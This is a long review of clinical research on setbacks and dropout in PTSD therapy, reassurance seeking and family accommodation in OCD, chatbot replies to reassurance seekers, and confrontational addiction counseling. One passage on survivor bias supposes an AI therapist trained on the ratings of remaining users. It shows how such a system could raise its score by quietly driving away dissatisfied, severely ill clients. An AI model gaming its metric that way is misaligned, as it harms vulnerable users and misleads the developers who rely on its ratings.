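Foa, Zoellner and colleagues (2002), in *Does Imaginal Exposure Exacerbate PTSD Symptoms?*, studied 76 women with chronic PTSD. Some began revisiting the traumatic memory in the third session and others later, so a difference in symptoms at session four would point to the memory work as the cause. Larsen, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2016), in *Symptom exacerbations in trauma-focused treatments*, report that 15.4 percent of the women who had begun were worse at that point, compared with 2.9 percent of those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

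Larsen's team looked at 192 women in two further trials. Sixty had PE. Ninety-eight had cognitive processing therapy (CPT), in which patients write an account of the trauma, reread it daily and learn to question the beliefs they have drawn from the trauma. The other 34 had CPT without the written account. The women filled in a 17-item PTSD questionnaire about once a week, and the researchers counted those whose scores rose by more than 6.15 points on its 51-point scale at least once during treatment. This happened to 28.6 percent of the women in full CPT, 20.0 percent in PE and 14.7 percent in CPT without the account.

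At session four, just after the memory work began, the rates were 13.4 percent in full CPT, 15 percent in PE and 2.9 percent in CPT without the account. Again the differences were not statistically significant. But Foa's team found nearly the same gap, and finding it twice makes it more likely that starting the memory work sets some people back for a week or so.

Not every rise comes from the treatment, though. Between the first assessment and session two, before anyone had written or retold anything, 14.7 percent of the women got worse by the same standard. The threshold helps explain this, because it equals one standard error of the difference between two measurements, the typical gap when a person fills in the same questionnaire twice without having changed. If such gaps follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of unchanged people will show a larger rise by chance. Chance rises are rarer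 during treatment because most patients are improving, but many of the recorded setbacks could still be noise or an unrelated bad week.

Symptom increases were much more common in ordinary clinics. Larsen, Mackintosh and colleagues (2022), in *Temporary PTSD symptom increases among individuals receiving CPT*, followed 183 patients whose therapists were still learning CPT. Of these patients, 67.3 percent had at least one temporary increase, but only 1.6 percent still had higher symptoms at the end.

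These patients completed the questionnaire at every session, and more measurements give more chances to detect a rise. In the earlier trials, full CPT allowed five comparisons between consecutive questionnaires. If the chance of a rise at each comparison were 6.5 percent, about 29 percent of patients would have at least one, which is close to the actual rate. The same chance across the eleven comparisons that twelve sessions allow would bring the figure to about 52 percent. More frequent measurement could therefore account for much of the difference, without treatment being any harsher in ordinary clinics. The researchers also mention the type of patient and the spacing of sessions as possible explanations.

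Other studies compare only the beginning and the end of treatment, so they miss any worsening that resolves before the end. A 1999 trial by Nicholas Tarrier and colleagues became a standard reference for critics of exposure because 31 percent of patients were worse after imaginal exposure, compared with 9.1 percent after cognitive therapy. But Tarrier's team counted patients as worse if their score rose by even one point on an interview scale that goes up to 136. Jayawickreme's team required a rise of more than 11.35 points on that scale and found that no one who completed treatment was worse.

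| Study | What counted as worse | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrier's trial | 1 point or more, start to end | 31% imaginal exposure, 9.1% cognitive therapy |
| Jayawickreme and colleagues | More than measurement error, start to end | 0% treated, 8.1% waiting list |
| Foa and colleagues | More than measurement error, at session four | 15.4% after starting memory work, 2.9% before |
| Larsen and colleagues, earlier trials | More than 6.15 points between checks | 14.7% to 28.6% |
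| Larsen and colleagues, ordinary clinics | A temporary increase, checked every session | 67.3% |

Patients who have a setback can still benefit from treatment. In Foa's study and in the ordinary clinics, they did as well in the end as those who did not have one, and were no more likely to quit. Among the 192 women, those with a setback did worse than the others. After treatment, 53 percent of them no longer had PTSD, compared with 87 percent of the rest. Even so, their average score halved, from 30 to 15, and for 64 percent of them the score had come back down by the next questionnaire.

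Timing may explain part of the difference between 53 and 87 percent. Ten of the women in full CPT had a setback at session ten of twelve, which left them little time to recover before the final assessment. Women who had one at session four ended only about 3 points higher than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Women with very large setbacks may be less likely to finish treatment. Of the 14 whose scores jumped by more than 12 points, four (29 percent) did not finish, compared with 15 percent of the whole sample, but 14 people are too few to be sure.

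Setbacks also occur in treatments without exposure. In a study of patients who received either PE or the antidepressant sertraline, 22 percent had temporary spikes of depression, and their outcomes were not significantly worse than those of other patients. That figure combines both treatments and covers only depression, so it cannot show that PE is as tolerable as sertraline. In a trial of Seeking Safety, a treatment for PTSD and addiction that does not use exposure, 38 percent of patients had an adverse event, the same rate as in a comparison group that attended classes on women's health.

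Waiting for treatment can be worse than any of these. *Sudden losses and sudden gains during a DBT-PTSD treatment* cites a trial with survivors of childhood sexual abuse in which PTSD symptoms rose in 5 percent of treated patients and 25 percent of those on the waiting list. However, the zero in the table excludes everyone who quit. For one of the four trials, Jayawickreme's team could check 49 women who had dropped out of PE or PE combined with cognitive therapy. Six percent had worsened by more than the measurement error, about the same as on the waiting list, and 59 percent had improved.

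## Dropout from trauma-focused therapy

Patients who find a treatment too hard can drop out. Schnurr, Chard and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, randomly assigned 916 American veterans to one of these two treatments, in what was then the largest trial of psychotherapy for PTSD. Most of the veterans had been in combat, and more than three quarters had another current psychiatric disorder. They could have 10 to 14 sessions, which lasted 90 minutes in prolonged exposure and 60 minutes in cognitive processing therapy.

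In the PE group 55.8 percent dropped out, compared with 46.6 percent in the CPT group, under a strict definition that included people who never started and nearly everyone who stopped before the tenth session. PTSD severity still fell slightly more with PE. On a clinician's interview scored from 0 to 80, both groups began at about 40 and ended treatment at 24.3 with PE and 27.2 with CPT. PE's advantage averaged 2.4 points across the end of treatment and two follow-ups (d = 0.17). The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect size under 0.25 would be too small to matter clinically, and six months after treatment the difference was no longer statistically significant.

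Those averages include the people who dropped out, some of whom must have improved. Of the 455 veterans in the PE group, 201 completed the treatment, but 332 were at least 10 points better at the end of it. Even if all 201 completers improved that much, so did at least 131 of the 254 who dropped out, or just over half. This figure is partly an estimate, because the researchers filled in missing outcomes statistically for 28 percent of the participants. If those participants did worse than the statistical model assumed, the true number is lower.

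Both groups were very satisfied, averaging 1.5 on a four-point scale where lower is better, even though their dropout rates differed. But only about 72 percent of the veterans took part in outcome measurement after treatment, and Schnurr and colleagues do not say how many of them rated their satisfaction. If the other 28 percent had averaged 3, the overall average would have been 1.9. The team did try to assess people who had left, and at least 125 of the 326 PE patients measured after treatment were dropouts. A clinic that hands out a form at the last session would miss patients who leave early.

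### Does working on the trauma make people leave?

PE and CPT both work directly on the trauma, so the trial cannot show whether that work makes patients drop out. A better comparison is present-centered therapy, which researchers devised as a control treatment. Patients learn about PTSD and talk through current problems with a supportive therapist, but do not go over the traumatic memory.

The 2019 Cochrane review *Present-centered therapy (PCT) for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults* found dropout about 14 percentage points lower with present-centered therapy than with trauma-focused therapy, across ten trials with 1,542 people. Trauma-focused therapy reduced symptoms more by the end of treatment, with a standardized difference of 0.32, but the difference was 0.17 six and twelve months later. Most of these trials were designed to test the trauma-focused treatment, which may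 have put present-centered therapy at a disadvantage.

More recent trials show a similar trade-off between benefit and dropout. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* (Bhattacharya, Goicoechea and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that compared cognitive behavioral therapy with a psychological placebo, a treatment that offers a therapist's time and attention without the supposedly active methods. In the seven PTSD trials, the therapy had only a small advantage (g = 0.14), and 21 percent of patients dropped out of it, compared with 15 percent for the placebo. Four of the seven used present-centered therapy as the placebo, which may be too effective to count as one. Two of them tested a form of cognitive behavioral therapy that did not process traumatic memories, so the figures don't reflect trauma-focused therapy alone.

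Elizabeth Penix-Smith and Joshua Swift combined 181 articles covering 124,092 American service members and veterans, and found an average dropout rate of 25.6 percent, according to HealthDay (2025). Rates varied widely between treatments, including two that Penix-Smith gave in *1-in-4 Veterans With PTSD Quit Therapy Before Resolving Trauma*.

| Treatment | Works on the trauma? | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
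| CPT, weekly | Yes | 40.1% |
| Virtual reality exposure, weekly | Yes | 37.2% |
| PE, weekly | Yes | 34.7% |
| Psychoeducation (teaching about PTSD) | No | 30.6% |
| Mindfulness-based stress reduction | No | 17.4% |
| Present-centered therapy, weekly | No | 16.1% |
| CPT in an intensive program | Yes | 8.5% |
| Group exposure, weekly | Yes | 6.9% |
| PE in an intensive program | Yes | 5.5% |

The intensive programs have some of the lowest dropout rates, which suggests that going over the trauma is not the main reason people leave. Psychoeducation doesn't involve going over the trauma, yet almost a third of its patients drop out. Penix-Smith was surprised by this pattern and pointed out that each treatment combines several elements, so it is hard to tell which ones affect dropout.

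Several reviews have found little or no link between trauma work and dropout. Lewis, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout from psychological therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults*, combined 115 randomized trials and found a small but significant difference, with 18 percent of patients leaving trauma-focused treatments and 14 percent leaving the others. They also describe earlier reviews that found no difference. Simpson, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy and acceptability of interventions for co-occurring PTSD and SUD*, examined 28 trials with people who had both PTSD and a substance use disorder. They found that trauma-focused treatments did not retain significantly fewer patients than comparison treatments, although an earlier review of 13 trials had found significantly lower retention in trauma-focused treatments.

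Some of the disagreement probably comes from how reviews compare treatments. A review by Zac Imel and colleagues, summarized in *Treating PTSD*, found that trauma focus did not predict dropout across all the trials it covered. But in three fairly large trials that included both kinds of treatment, 36 percent of patients left trauma-specific therapy and 22 percent left present-centered therapy. Trials differ in their patients, clinics and rules for counting dropouts, which can easily hide an effect of this size. These conditions are the same for both groups within a trial, so the direct comparisons are better evidence. They suggest that trauma-specific therapy does lead more patients to drop out than present-centered therapy, perhaps 14 more in every 100 who start.

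People also drop out of inactive control groups, which require almost nothing of them. *Psychosocial interventions for survivors of rape and sexual assault experienced during adulthood* (O'Doherty, Whelan and colleagues, 2023) found that about 29 percent of people in treatment dropped out, compared with about 34 percent in inactive control groups. These figures come from only 242 people, and the difference could be due to chance.

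A single dropout rate is hard to interpret because trials define completion differently. Horton, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing in posttraumatic stress disorder therapy*, examined how PTSD trials defined completion for 283 treatment groups. For 37.5 percent of the groups, the definition was no more than some version of "completed treatment". Another 22.3 percent required every session, and 21.2 percent required only part of the course. A patient who stops after nine of twelve sessions could therefore be a completer in one trial and a dropout in another. *Dropout From Trauma-Focused Treatment for PTSD in a Naturalistic Setting* reports that only 15.4 percent of 195 adults left trauma-focused therapy in routine care at three outpatient centers, and that younger patients were more likely to leave.

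### What people who stopped say about it

*Treatment-Related Beliefs and Reactions among Trauma-Focused Therapy Completers and Discontinuers* (Alpert, Gowdy-Jaehnig and colleagues, 2024) compared interviews with 66 veterans who had quit PE or CPT within six sessions and 51 who had finished. Both groups described similar amounts of continuing or worsening symptoms. Those who finished tended to see a difficult period as a stage in getting better, while those who quit took it as a sign that the treatment was failing or doing damage. The interviews therefore do not support the obvious explanation for dropout, that treatment made the patients who quit feel worse than it made the others feel.

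About half of those who quit recalled believing at first that treatment would help, a larger share than among those who finished, and one had expected "an instant cure". Later they were more likely than those who finished to say that the exercises were too much for them. One described spending the rest of the day after a session stuck in the memory. They also worried more about how treatment was affecting their lives, and some feared losing a job or a partner. Those who finished reported more help from their therapists with the exercises.

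These accounts are from memory, and knowing how treatment ended could have affected whether a patient remembered his worst week as a stage in recovery or as a warning. Some of those who quit may also have been right to see it as a warning. Nobody knows how they would have done if they had stayed, and finishing did not guarantee recovery, since 32 of the 51 who finished still scored in the range for probable PTSD.

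Few of those who quit had left because they were well, as only five of the 66 scored below the PTSD cut-off. This can be consistent with Schnurr's trial, in which about half of the PE dropouts or more improved, because a person whose score falls by 10 points can still have severe symptoms. Some of Schnurr's dropouts also attended seven, eight or nine sessions, whereas Alpert's team studied only people who left by the sixth, partly to avoid counting patients who had recovered quickly.

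If the interviews are accurate, asking clients how distressing the session was would do little to identify those about to drop out. Asking what they think the distress means might work better.

### Ways to keep more people in treatment

Holding sessions more often looks like the most promising way to reduce dropout, at least for PE. Horton and colleagues compared weekly with more frequent treatment across 66 trials. Frequency made no detectable difference to dropout overall or for CPT, but the predicted probability of completing PE was 19.2 percent higher with more than one session a week. This comparison between trials is open to the same objections as the earlier ones, because clinics that offer frequent sessions may attract patients with more time or determination.

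Randomized comparisons avoid that problem. Leithner, Schreyer and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dosage and intensity in trauma-focused treatments*, found four trials that assigned patients to an intensive or a standard schedule of the same treatment. Patients on the intensive schedules had about 1.8 times the odds of finishing, and symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The difference in completion came from two trials of prolonged exposure. In one, 86 percent of patients finished the intensive schedule and 76 percent the standard one; in the other, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. In the remaining two trials, the schedule made practically no difference to completion.

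Both successful trials held ten sessions within about two weeks. A patient on that schedule has only a day or so to dread the next session, and a temporary rise in symptoms may pass before she concludes that the treatment is failing. This explanation would fit the interviews, though the trials did not test it. Few people can give up two weeks for therapy, and Penix-Smith notes that intensive programs are hard to reach in rural areas.

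Financial incentives can also help more patients finish treatment. Leithner and colleagues list two small trials in which incentives raised completion of prolonged exposure (PE) from 20 to 90 percent and from 29 to 89 percent. Patients with incentives improved no more than those without in the first trial, but appeared to do better in the second. With 10 to 18 people in each group, neither trial is strong evidence about symptoms, but the first illustrates that better attendance may not bring greater improvement.

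Another approach is to use a less demanding treatment. In written exposure therapy, patients write about the trauma over a few sessions and do less homework than in PE or CPT. Leithner and colleagues include three trials that compared it with these longer treatments, which 56 to 64 percent of patients completed. In one trial, CPT reduced symptoms clearly more than written exposure did (g = 0.55). In the other two, CPT and PE had small advantages (0.13 and 0.15) that could be due to chance. Patients may therefore benefit slightly or moderately less from written exposure. Leithner and colleagues treat it as a comparison condition and don't list its completion rates, so their figures don't show how many more patients complete it.

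### Average benefit per person who starts

Intention-to-treat analysis can compare average improvement as well as recovery rates. Suppose 45 percent of patients who start a demanding treatment finish it and improve by 12 points, while those who leave improve by 4. The average improvement across everyone who starts is 0.45 × 12 + 0.55 × 4 = 7.6 points. Suppose 80 percent finish a gentler treatment and improve by 8 points, while those who leave improve by 3. The average is then 0.80 × 8 + 0.20 × 3 = 7.0 points. The demanding treatment has a slightly higher average improvement, although more than half of its patients leave.

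The result depends heavily on how much the people who left improve. If they improve by 2 points instead of 4, the demanding treatment averages 6.5, which is lower than the other treatment's average. The two treatments tie when the people who left improve by about 2.9 points.

Even the right average does not determine which treatment a particular person should choose. In this example, most people who start the demanding treatment gain 4 points, and most who start the gentler one gain 8. Someone could sensibly choose the demanding treatment if she is confident of finishing it, or the gentler one if she doubts she will finish. Schnurr and colleagues recommend that patients and clinicians choose the treatment together, even though PE had slightly better results.

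### Ratings from the people who stay

Dropout also distorts session ratings, because clients who leave stop giving them. This is survivor bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. Suppose 100 clients use an AI therapist. Sixty rate their sessions 38 out of 40 on the Session Rating Scale and forty rate them 30, for an average of 34.8. If thirty of the dissatisfied clients then leave, the average among the remaining seventy rises to 36.9, even though nobody's sessions have improved.

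If the developer had instead kept all forty dissatisfied clients and improved their sessions enough to raise their ratings to 32, the average would have been only 35.6. An AI trained to maximize the average rating of its remaining users would therefore gain more by losing thirty of these clients than by serving all forty a little better. It could lose them without being rude, by pressing exposure on hesitant clients in the first session or by being of no use to anyone with severe symptoms.

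Keeping each departed client's last rating in the average would remove this advantage, since the figure would stay at 34.8, but it would not show how those clients fared afterwards. Penalizing every departure would make the AI lose points when a client left after recovering and reward it for holding on to people who no longer needed it. The developer would have to ask clients about their symptoms after they leave to find out whether they had recovered or given up. Schnurr's team tried to follow up with every patient and still lacked outcome data for more than a quarter of them.

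## Reassurance and family accommodation

At breakfast, a man with OCD asks his wife whether he could have caught HIV from a clinic door handle. She says HIV doesn't spread that way, and he relaxes and eats. At eleven he texts to ask whether blood on the handle would make a difference. At lunch he remembers a scratch on his palm and texts again. At six he asks whether she is really sure, because she answered so fast that she may not have thought about it. At bedtime he wants her to say it once more while looking at him.

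Her first answer told him everything he needed to know, but he kept asking because the doubt came back. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, suggest asking how a person knew when to stop. Someone who wants practical help stops when the task is finished, whereas someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The three researchers proposed this test for people who use AI, and nobody has yet checked how well it works, but it fits the husband's day. Each answer brings relief, which rewards him for asking (negative reinforcement), but leaves something uncertain for him to ask about next.

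Health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, can produce the same pattern. A person might ask one doctor after another whether a mole has darkened. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed twenty people with either OCD or health anxiety and found that reassurance seeking was similar in the two groups. They also asked about seeking support, which they distinguished from seeking certainty about a threat. None of the participants with health anxiety reported seeking support.

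Outsiders can recognize reassurance seeking fairly reliably, at least in writing. In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Wang (2026) had three people sort 100 online posts. A post counted as reassurance seeking if the writer felt threatened and did at least one of the following: demanded certainty, kept asking despite earlier answers, wanted a judgment confirmed, or spiraled into catastrophic thinking. The sorters' agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Posts about relationships were harder to classify because a writer might ask for practical advice and also ask whether she was wrong to feel hurt.

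### Accommodation and severity

When the wife answers for the fifth time, she is accommodating the disorder, which means changing her behavior to spare her husband distress. Relatives also check locks for the person, supply soap for washing rituals, rearrange family routines and help the person avoid triggers. According to *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress*, more than 90 percent of parents of children with OCD report doing some of this. In *A cross-sectional study of insight and family accommodation in pediatric obsessive-compulsive disorder*, 19 of 35 parents chose one of the two highest answers when asked about giving reassurance.

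Patients whose families accommodate more tend to have worse symptoms. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reviews seventeen studies, all but one of which found a significant association. The strength of that association varies widely. In one study, relatives' participation in rituals correlated at 0.52 with the severity of obsessions and at 0.54 with that of compulsions. In two others, accommodation correlated with contamination and cleaning compulsions at only 0.18 and 0.26. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which ranges from about 3 percent to 29 percent.

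Even the largest of these correlations would not show that accommodation makes OCD worse, because more severe OCD could also lead to more accommodation. A mother whose son screams for two hours when she refuses to reassure him will probably give in, and the sicker he is, the more often she will face that choice. Both explanations could be true. Studies of the people who seek reassurance have the same problem. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave questionnaires to 53 patients and 591 other people, and found that guilt rose with the intensity of reassurance seeking. Guilt could lead people to seek reassurance, or they could feel guilty about having asked again.

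Studies that follow people over time get somewhat closer to an answer. Wang cites work by Allison Meyer, Susan Silva and John Curry, who questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found that anxiety and reassurance seeking rose and fell together. Because this link is within the same person, it can't merely reflect anxious people asking for more reassurance than others do. But it doesn't show whether seeking reassurance one day makes anxiety worse the next.

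An experiment by Mark Leonhart and Adam Radomsky, which Wang also cites, does establish a cause, but for a different step in the cycle. Giving people an inflated sense of responsibility made them seek more reassurance. This helps explain why the husband asks, but not how his wife's answers affect him. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign who gets an answer, then measure anxiety and further questions hours later, because after five minutes the answer would probably seem to have helped.

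### Treating the child through the parents

Better evidence comes from trials in which therapists persuade relatives to accommodate less. The best known program is SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), in which the therapist never treats the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a Dutch study protocol, describes twelve weekly one-hour sessions. Parents first learn the reasons for the program and practice supportive replies. They then list everything they do to accommodate the child and pick one thing to change. They write the child a letter announcing the change, follow a detailed plan to carry it out, and choose the next target once they have reduced the first. Further modules prepare them for the child's protests.

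The child doesn't have to take part in SPACE, so it can start even when a child refuses therapy. It also relies on parents changing their own behavior, which they can control. For example, a father whose daughter worries about burglars can stop rechecking the windows for her, even though he can't make her stop worrying.

In 2020, Eli Lebowitz and colleagues published a randomized noninferiority trial comparing SPACE with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for the child. A noninferiority trial tests whether a treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. For example, the margin might be 3 points on an anxiety scale. If children in the new treatment end up 1 point more anxious than those in the established one, with a plausible range from 1 point less to 2.5 points more, the new treatment passes because even the unfavorable end of the range is within the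 margin. If the range extended to 4 points more, the result would be inconclusive.

SPACE was noninferior to CBT. *Mindful Parenting Group Intervention for Parents of Children with Anxiety Disorders* describes the two treatments as equally effective in reducing children's anxiety, which slightly overstates the result because a noninferiority trial can't rule out a small difference. CBT is also an imperfect standard, since up to 40 percent of children who receive it improve very little, according to *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* group for parents. Still, it is remarkable that children could do about as well without meeting a therapist.

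The result supports the idea that accommodation helps maintain anxiety but doesn't prove it, because SPACE also gives parents an hour of professional attention each week and teaches them a new way of talking to their child, and either could help. Reducing accommodation is also a kind of exposure. If a mother stops lying beside her son until he falls asleep, he spends that time alone in the dark and can find out that nothing bad happens. SPACE may therefore work for much the same reason as exposure in CBT, except that the parents arrange the exposure at home.

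Simply involving parents doesn't seem to be enough. Adding parent training to CBT for children has not improved short-term results. This may be because those programs covered many parenting habits and did not concentrate on accommodation, but a comparison across separate studies can't confirm that.

Later studies have tested SPACE in ordinary clinics, with weaker designs. In *Tele-SPACE*, a hospital clinic offered it by video to groups of mothers, and 77.3 percent completed it. The researchers analyzed records for 50 mothers of children aged 6 to 18. After treatment, the mothers reported accommodating less and described their children as less anxious. There was no comparison group, and families often seek help when problems are at their worst, so some of the children would probably have improved anyway. The mothers had also become less anxious and depressed, which could have changed how they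 saw their children. The children's own reports, which avoid this second problem, also showed less separation anxiety.

The Dutch study will follow individual families through baseline periods of different lengths before treatment. Because the lengths differ, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if each child improved only after their family started treatment. The study is about OCD, whereas the trial against CBT was about childhood anxiety disorders. Neither includes married adults, so applying the results to the husband and the door handle requires some extrapolation.

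### Declining to answer without being cold

The wife could refuse to discuss HIV ever again, but her husband would then be alone with his fear and might conclude that she was tired of him. SPACE teaches parents to do two things in one reply: acknowledge that the child is afraid, and express confidence that the child can cope. Adapted for a couple, it might go like this:

"I can see how scared you are. We agreed that I'd answer that question once, and I have. It's a horrible feeling, and I know you can get through the evening with it. Come and help me cook."

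This reply accepts that he is frightened without discussing whether he is in danger. It also refers to an agreement, which matters because a refusal feels different to someone who helped plan it. In SPACE the parents choose the change, but their letter at least tells the child what they will do. They also start with one accommodation instead of withdrawing them all at once.

The person seeking reassurance can practice too. The psychologist Jordan Karr, in *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026), has clients set a timer for five minutes, and later for longer, when they feel the urge to ask. Some learn to answer the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not." Because shame often accompanies these fears, Karr also invites clients to write down how they would comfort a friend in the same situation. These are a clinician's suggestions, not trial results.

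Relatives can still give information. If a man doesn't know how HIV spreads, they should tell him once, clearly. Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the delay, discomfort and doubt that a person's surroundings leave in place, and they stress that more of it isn't always better. Someone whose family never answered any questions would not be well placed to recover.

Reassurance seeking is a safety behavior, something people do to prevent a feared harm or to feel protected from it, like sitting near the exit, carrying pills or washing after touching a handle. In theory, all safety behaviors interfere with exposure because the person can credit them for the good outcome. But hygienic wipes, in a study that Craske's group cites, and the therapist's company, in Pittig's records, did not seem to make exposure less useful. Using a wipe once, or having company on a first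 attempt, may therefore do little harm, especially if the person would otherwise not try at all, but this is quite different from having the same question answered five times a day.

In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Frank (2026) interviewed 24 adults with OCD, who named reassurance from clinicians among the things they felt AI could not replace. They may have meant ordinary kindness rather than repeated answers. But if the husband had to rate his wife's replies that evening, he would quite possibly score "No, you're fine" above an invitation to help with the cooking.

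### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

People can give only so much reassurance, because spouses get tired and doctors have other patients. Friars and Flynn (2025) argue in *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, that chatbots lack these limits. Chatbots are polite at any hour, adapt to each new version of the question, and give none of the social signals that a person has asked enough. Karr describes a study in which people tended to turn to others for reassurance when they wanted emotional support, and to the internet when they felt ashamed or feared judgment. So a man who is too ashamed to ask his wife about an intrusive sexual thought may well ask a chatbot.

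For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, the writers described compulsively seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it, or having it make decisions. One writer said that friends thought the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped, but the questions were now going to ChatGPT. If those friends had filled in a questionnaire on accommodation, it would have recorded the same false improvement. Another writer wasn't looking for reassurance, but got drawn into new worries by the AI answers that appear above search results.

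The posts don't show how common the pattern is. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT and took the ones the site ranked as most relevant, so 31 percent is not an estimate for people with OCD, or even for users of the forum. A single researcher classified the posts, and the diagnoses were the writers' own. The posts also don't show how much harm the chatbots did. One writer had felt more anxious since using ChatGPT for reassurance and wondered whether it was the cause. Another, expecting disapproval from the forum, insisted that AI reassurance always ended the spiral. That second writer would presumably give the chatbot an excellent rating that honestly reflected their relief.

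Chatbots' replies are easier to study than their effects. Wang turned 360 reassurance-seeking posts into prompts and gave each one to four models. GPT-5.4 then judged the replies on eight behaviors, including these five:

| Behavior in the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certainty than the facts allow | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Telling the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
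| Inviting further analysis or discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Stating limits or uncertainty | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Pointing out the reassurance-seeking pattern | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

The open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, mostly gave a definite answer right away. The two commercial models were more cautious but usually kept the conversation going. Many replies were partly helpful and partly unhelpful. A 21-year-old with an intense fear of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked whether thinking about the disease could cause it. GPT-5.4 said no, explained that reassurance helps only briefly, and suggested a single visit to a doctor. It then offered to review whether the symptoms fit anxiety better than ALS, the kind of checking it had just warned about.

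These percentages probably overstate the problem. The judge counted the "no" in the ALS reply toward excessive certainty, although thinking about ALS can't cause it. It also counted even mild instances of a behavior. People had checked how well GPT-5.4 identified reassurance-seeking posts, but not how well it scored the replies, some of which it had written. Two thirds of the prompts concerned decisions, relationships or self-worth rather than health and safety, and the people who wrote them did not necessarily have OCD. The scoring also had no category for expressing confidence in the user, which is half of a supportive reply in SPACE. When someone leaving a ten-year relationship asked Claude to confirm that it wasn't a mistake, Claude declined and suggested that needing outside validation might be part of the problem. That reply scored highly for pointing out the pattern, but a worried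 person could easily hear it as criticism.

A larger test had more favorable results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, each with six aims, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second AI scored how concerning the chatbots' behavior was, from 1 to 10. Among the vulnerabilities, scores were lowest for OCD and highest for psychosis and mania. Among the aims, scores were lowest when users wanted reassurance or quick relief. Scores for OCD were higher mainly when users sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky plan.

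The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. "No, you can't catch HIV from a door handle" is much less alarming than a reply that encourages a delusion, so it could score low for concern even if it was the fifth such answer that day. Only one of the thirty user profiles combined OCD with reassurance seeking. It accounted for 27 conversations, none longer than ten exchanges. Concern rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for OCD than for psychosis or mania. A test limited to one conversation can't show whether a user closes the chat, feels better for an hour and then opens a new one to seek reassurance again.

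Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure. They propose experiments that keep the source the same and vary features of the reply, such as how quickly it comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits the person's fear, and how often the person can ask again. If a chatbot and a spouse who answer in the same way have the same effect, the harm would come from the answers rather than from AI.

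In the meantime, they suggest treating the chatbot much like an accommodating relative. A patient might begin by asking only one question per worry, without rephrasing it, then make small decisions before consulting the AI, and later make them without it. The patient can still use it to draft emails or plan exposure exercises. Patients can also instruct a chatbot to refuse reassurance, but models don't always follow such instructions, and a frightened person can open a new session without them. Some patients may start repeatedly checking that the chatbot still refuses.

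## Confrontation in addiction counseling

In the middle of the twentieth century, American addiction counselors developed a confrontational style of treatment. Like exposure therapists, they believed that discomfort would help. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) illustrates the style with a 1983 *Wall Street Journal* account of a company's treatment of an executive who drank. Colleagues surrounded him at a surprise meeting, criticized his work and threatened to fire him. When he tried to deny that he had a drinking problem, the medical director told him to shut up, saying that alcoholics are liars.

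### Breaking down denial

Confrontation ranged from frank feedback to ridicule, screamed insults and deliberate humiliation. Much of it came from Synanon, a community of recovering addicts that grew out of a discussion meeting Charles Dederich started in California in 1958. Its members played the Game, a leaderless group session in which they attacked one another's excuses and pretensions. Early communities of this kind also made members shave their heads or wear a diaper, a toilet seat or an insulting sign. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programs were modeled on Synanon. Hazelden, a well-known treatment center in Minnesota, began putting patients on a "hot seat" in 1967. The patient sat in the middle of the group while the others went through a list of 23 traits, 22 of them defects.

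The rationale for confrontation drew on the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout, who wrote in the 1940s and 1950s that alcoholics had inflated egos and defenses, such as denial, that kept them from seeing themselves accurately. In this theory, they recovered only after hitting bottom and surrendering, and a therapist could make this happen sooner by breaking down their defenses. A gentle conversation would not get through to the drinker, who would keep drinking and might die of it. Charles Dederich, the founder of Synanon, called his method "emotional surgery". Relatives who made excuses for a drinker were said to be "enabling" him, an idea similar to the later argument about families who accommodate OCD.

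Synanon's defenders could also point to people who got clean there for the first time in years, when few other treatments existed. Members confronted one another, and they supported one another just as intensely. David Deitch, a leader of the movement, complained in the early 1980s that later programs had copied the cruelty without the redeeming qualities. In many of those programs, staff could confront clients but clients could not confront them back, and courts had sent some of the clients there.

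The theory left clients almost no way to object, because counselors took anger or disagreement as more denial, and therefore as a reason to push harder. White and Miller think the counselors were causing much of the denial, since people who are accused and belittled usually defend themselves. Studies of patients in alcohol treatment found no typical set of defenses, and in one group the patients with more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better.

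Hazelden had given up confrontation by 1985 and said so publicly. But in a 2001 survey, 46 percent of addiction treatment staff still agreed that the field should use more of it.

### A trial of two counseling styles

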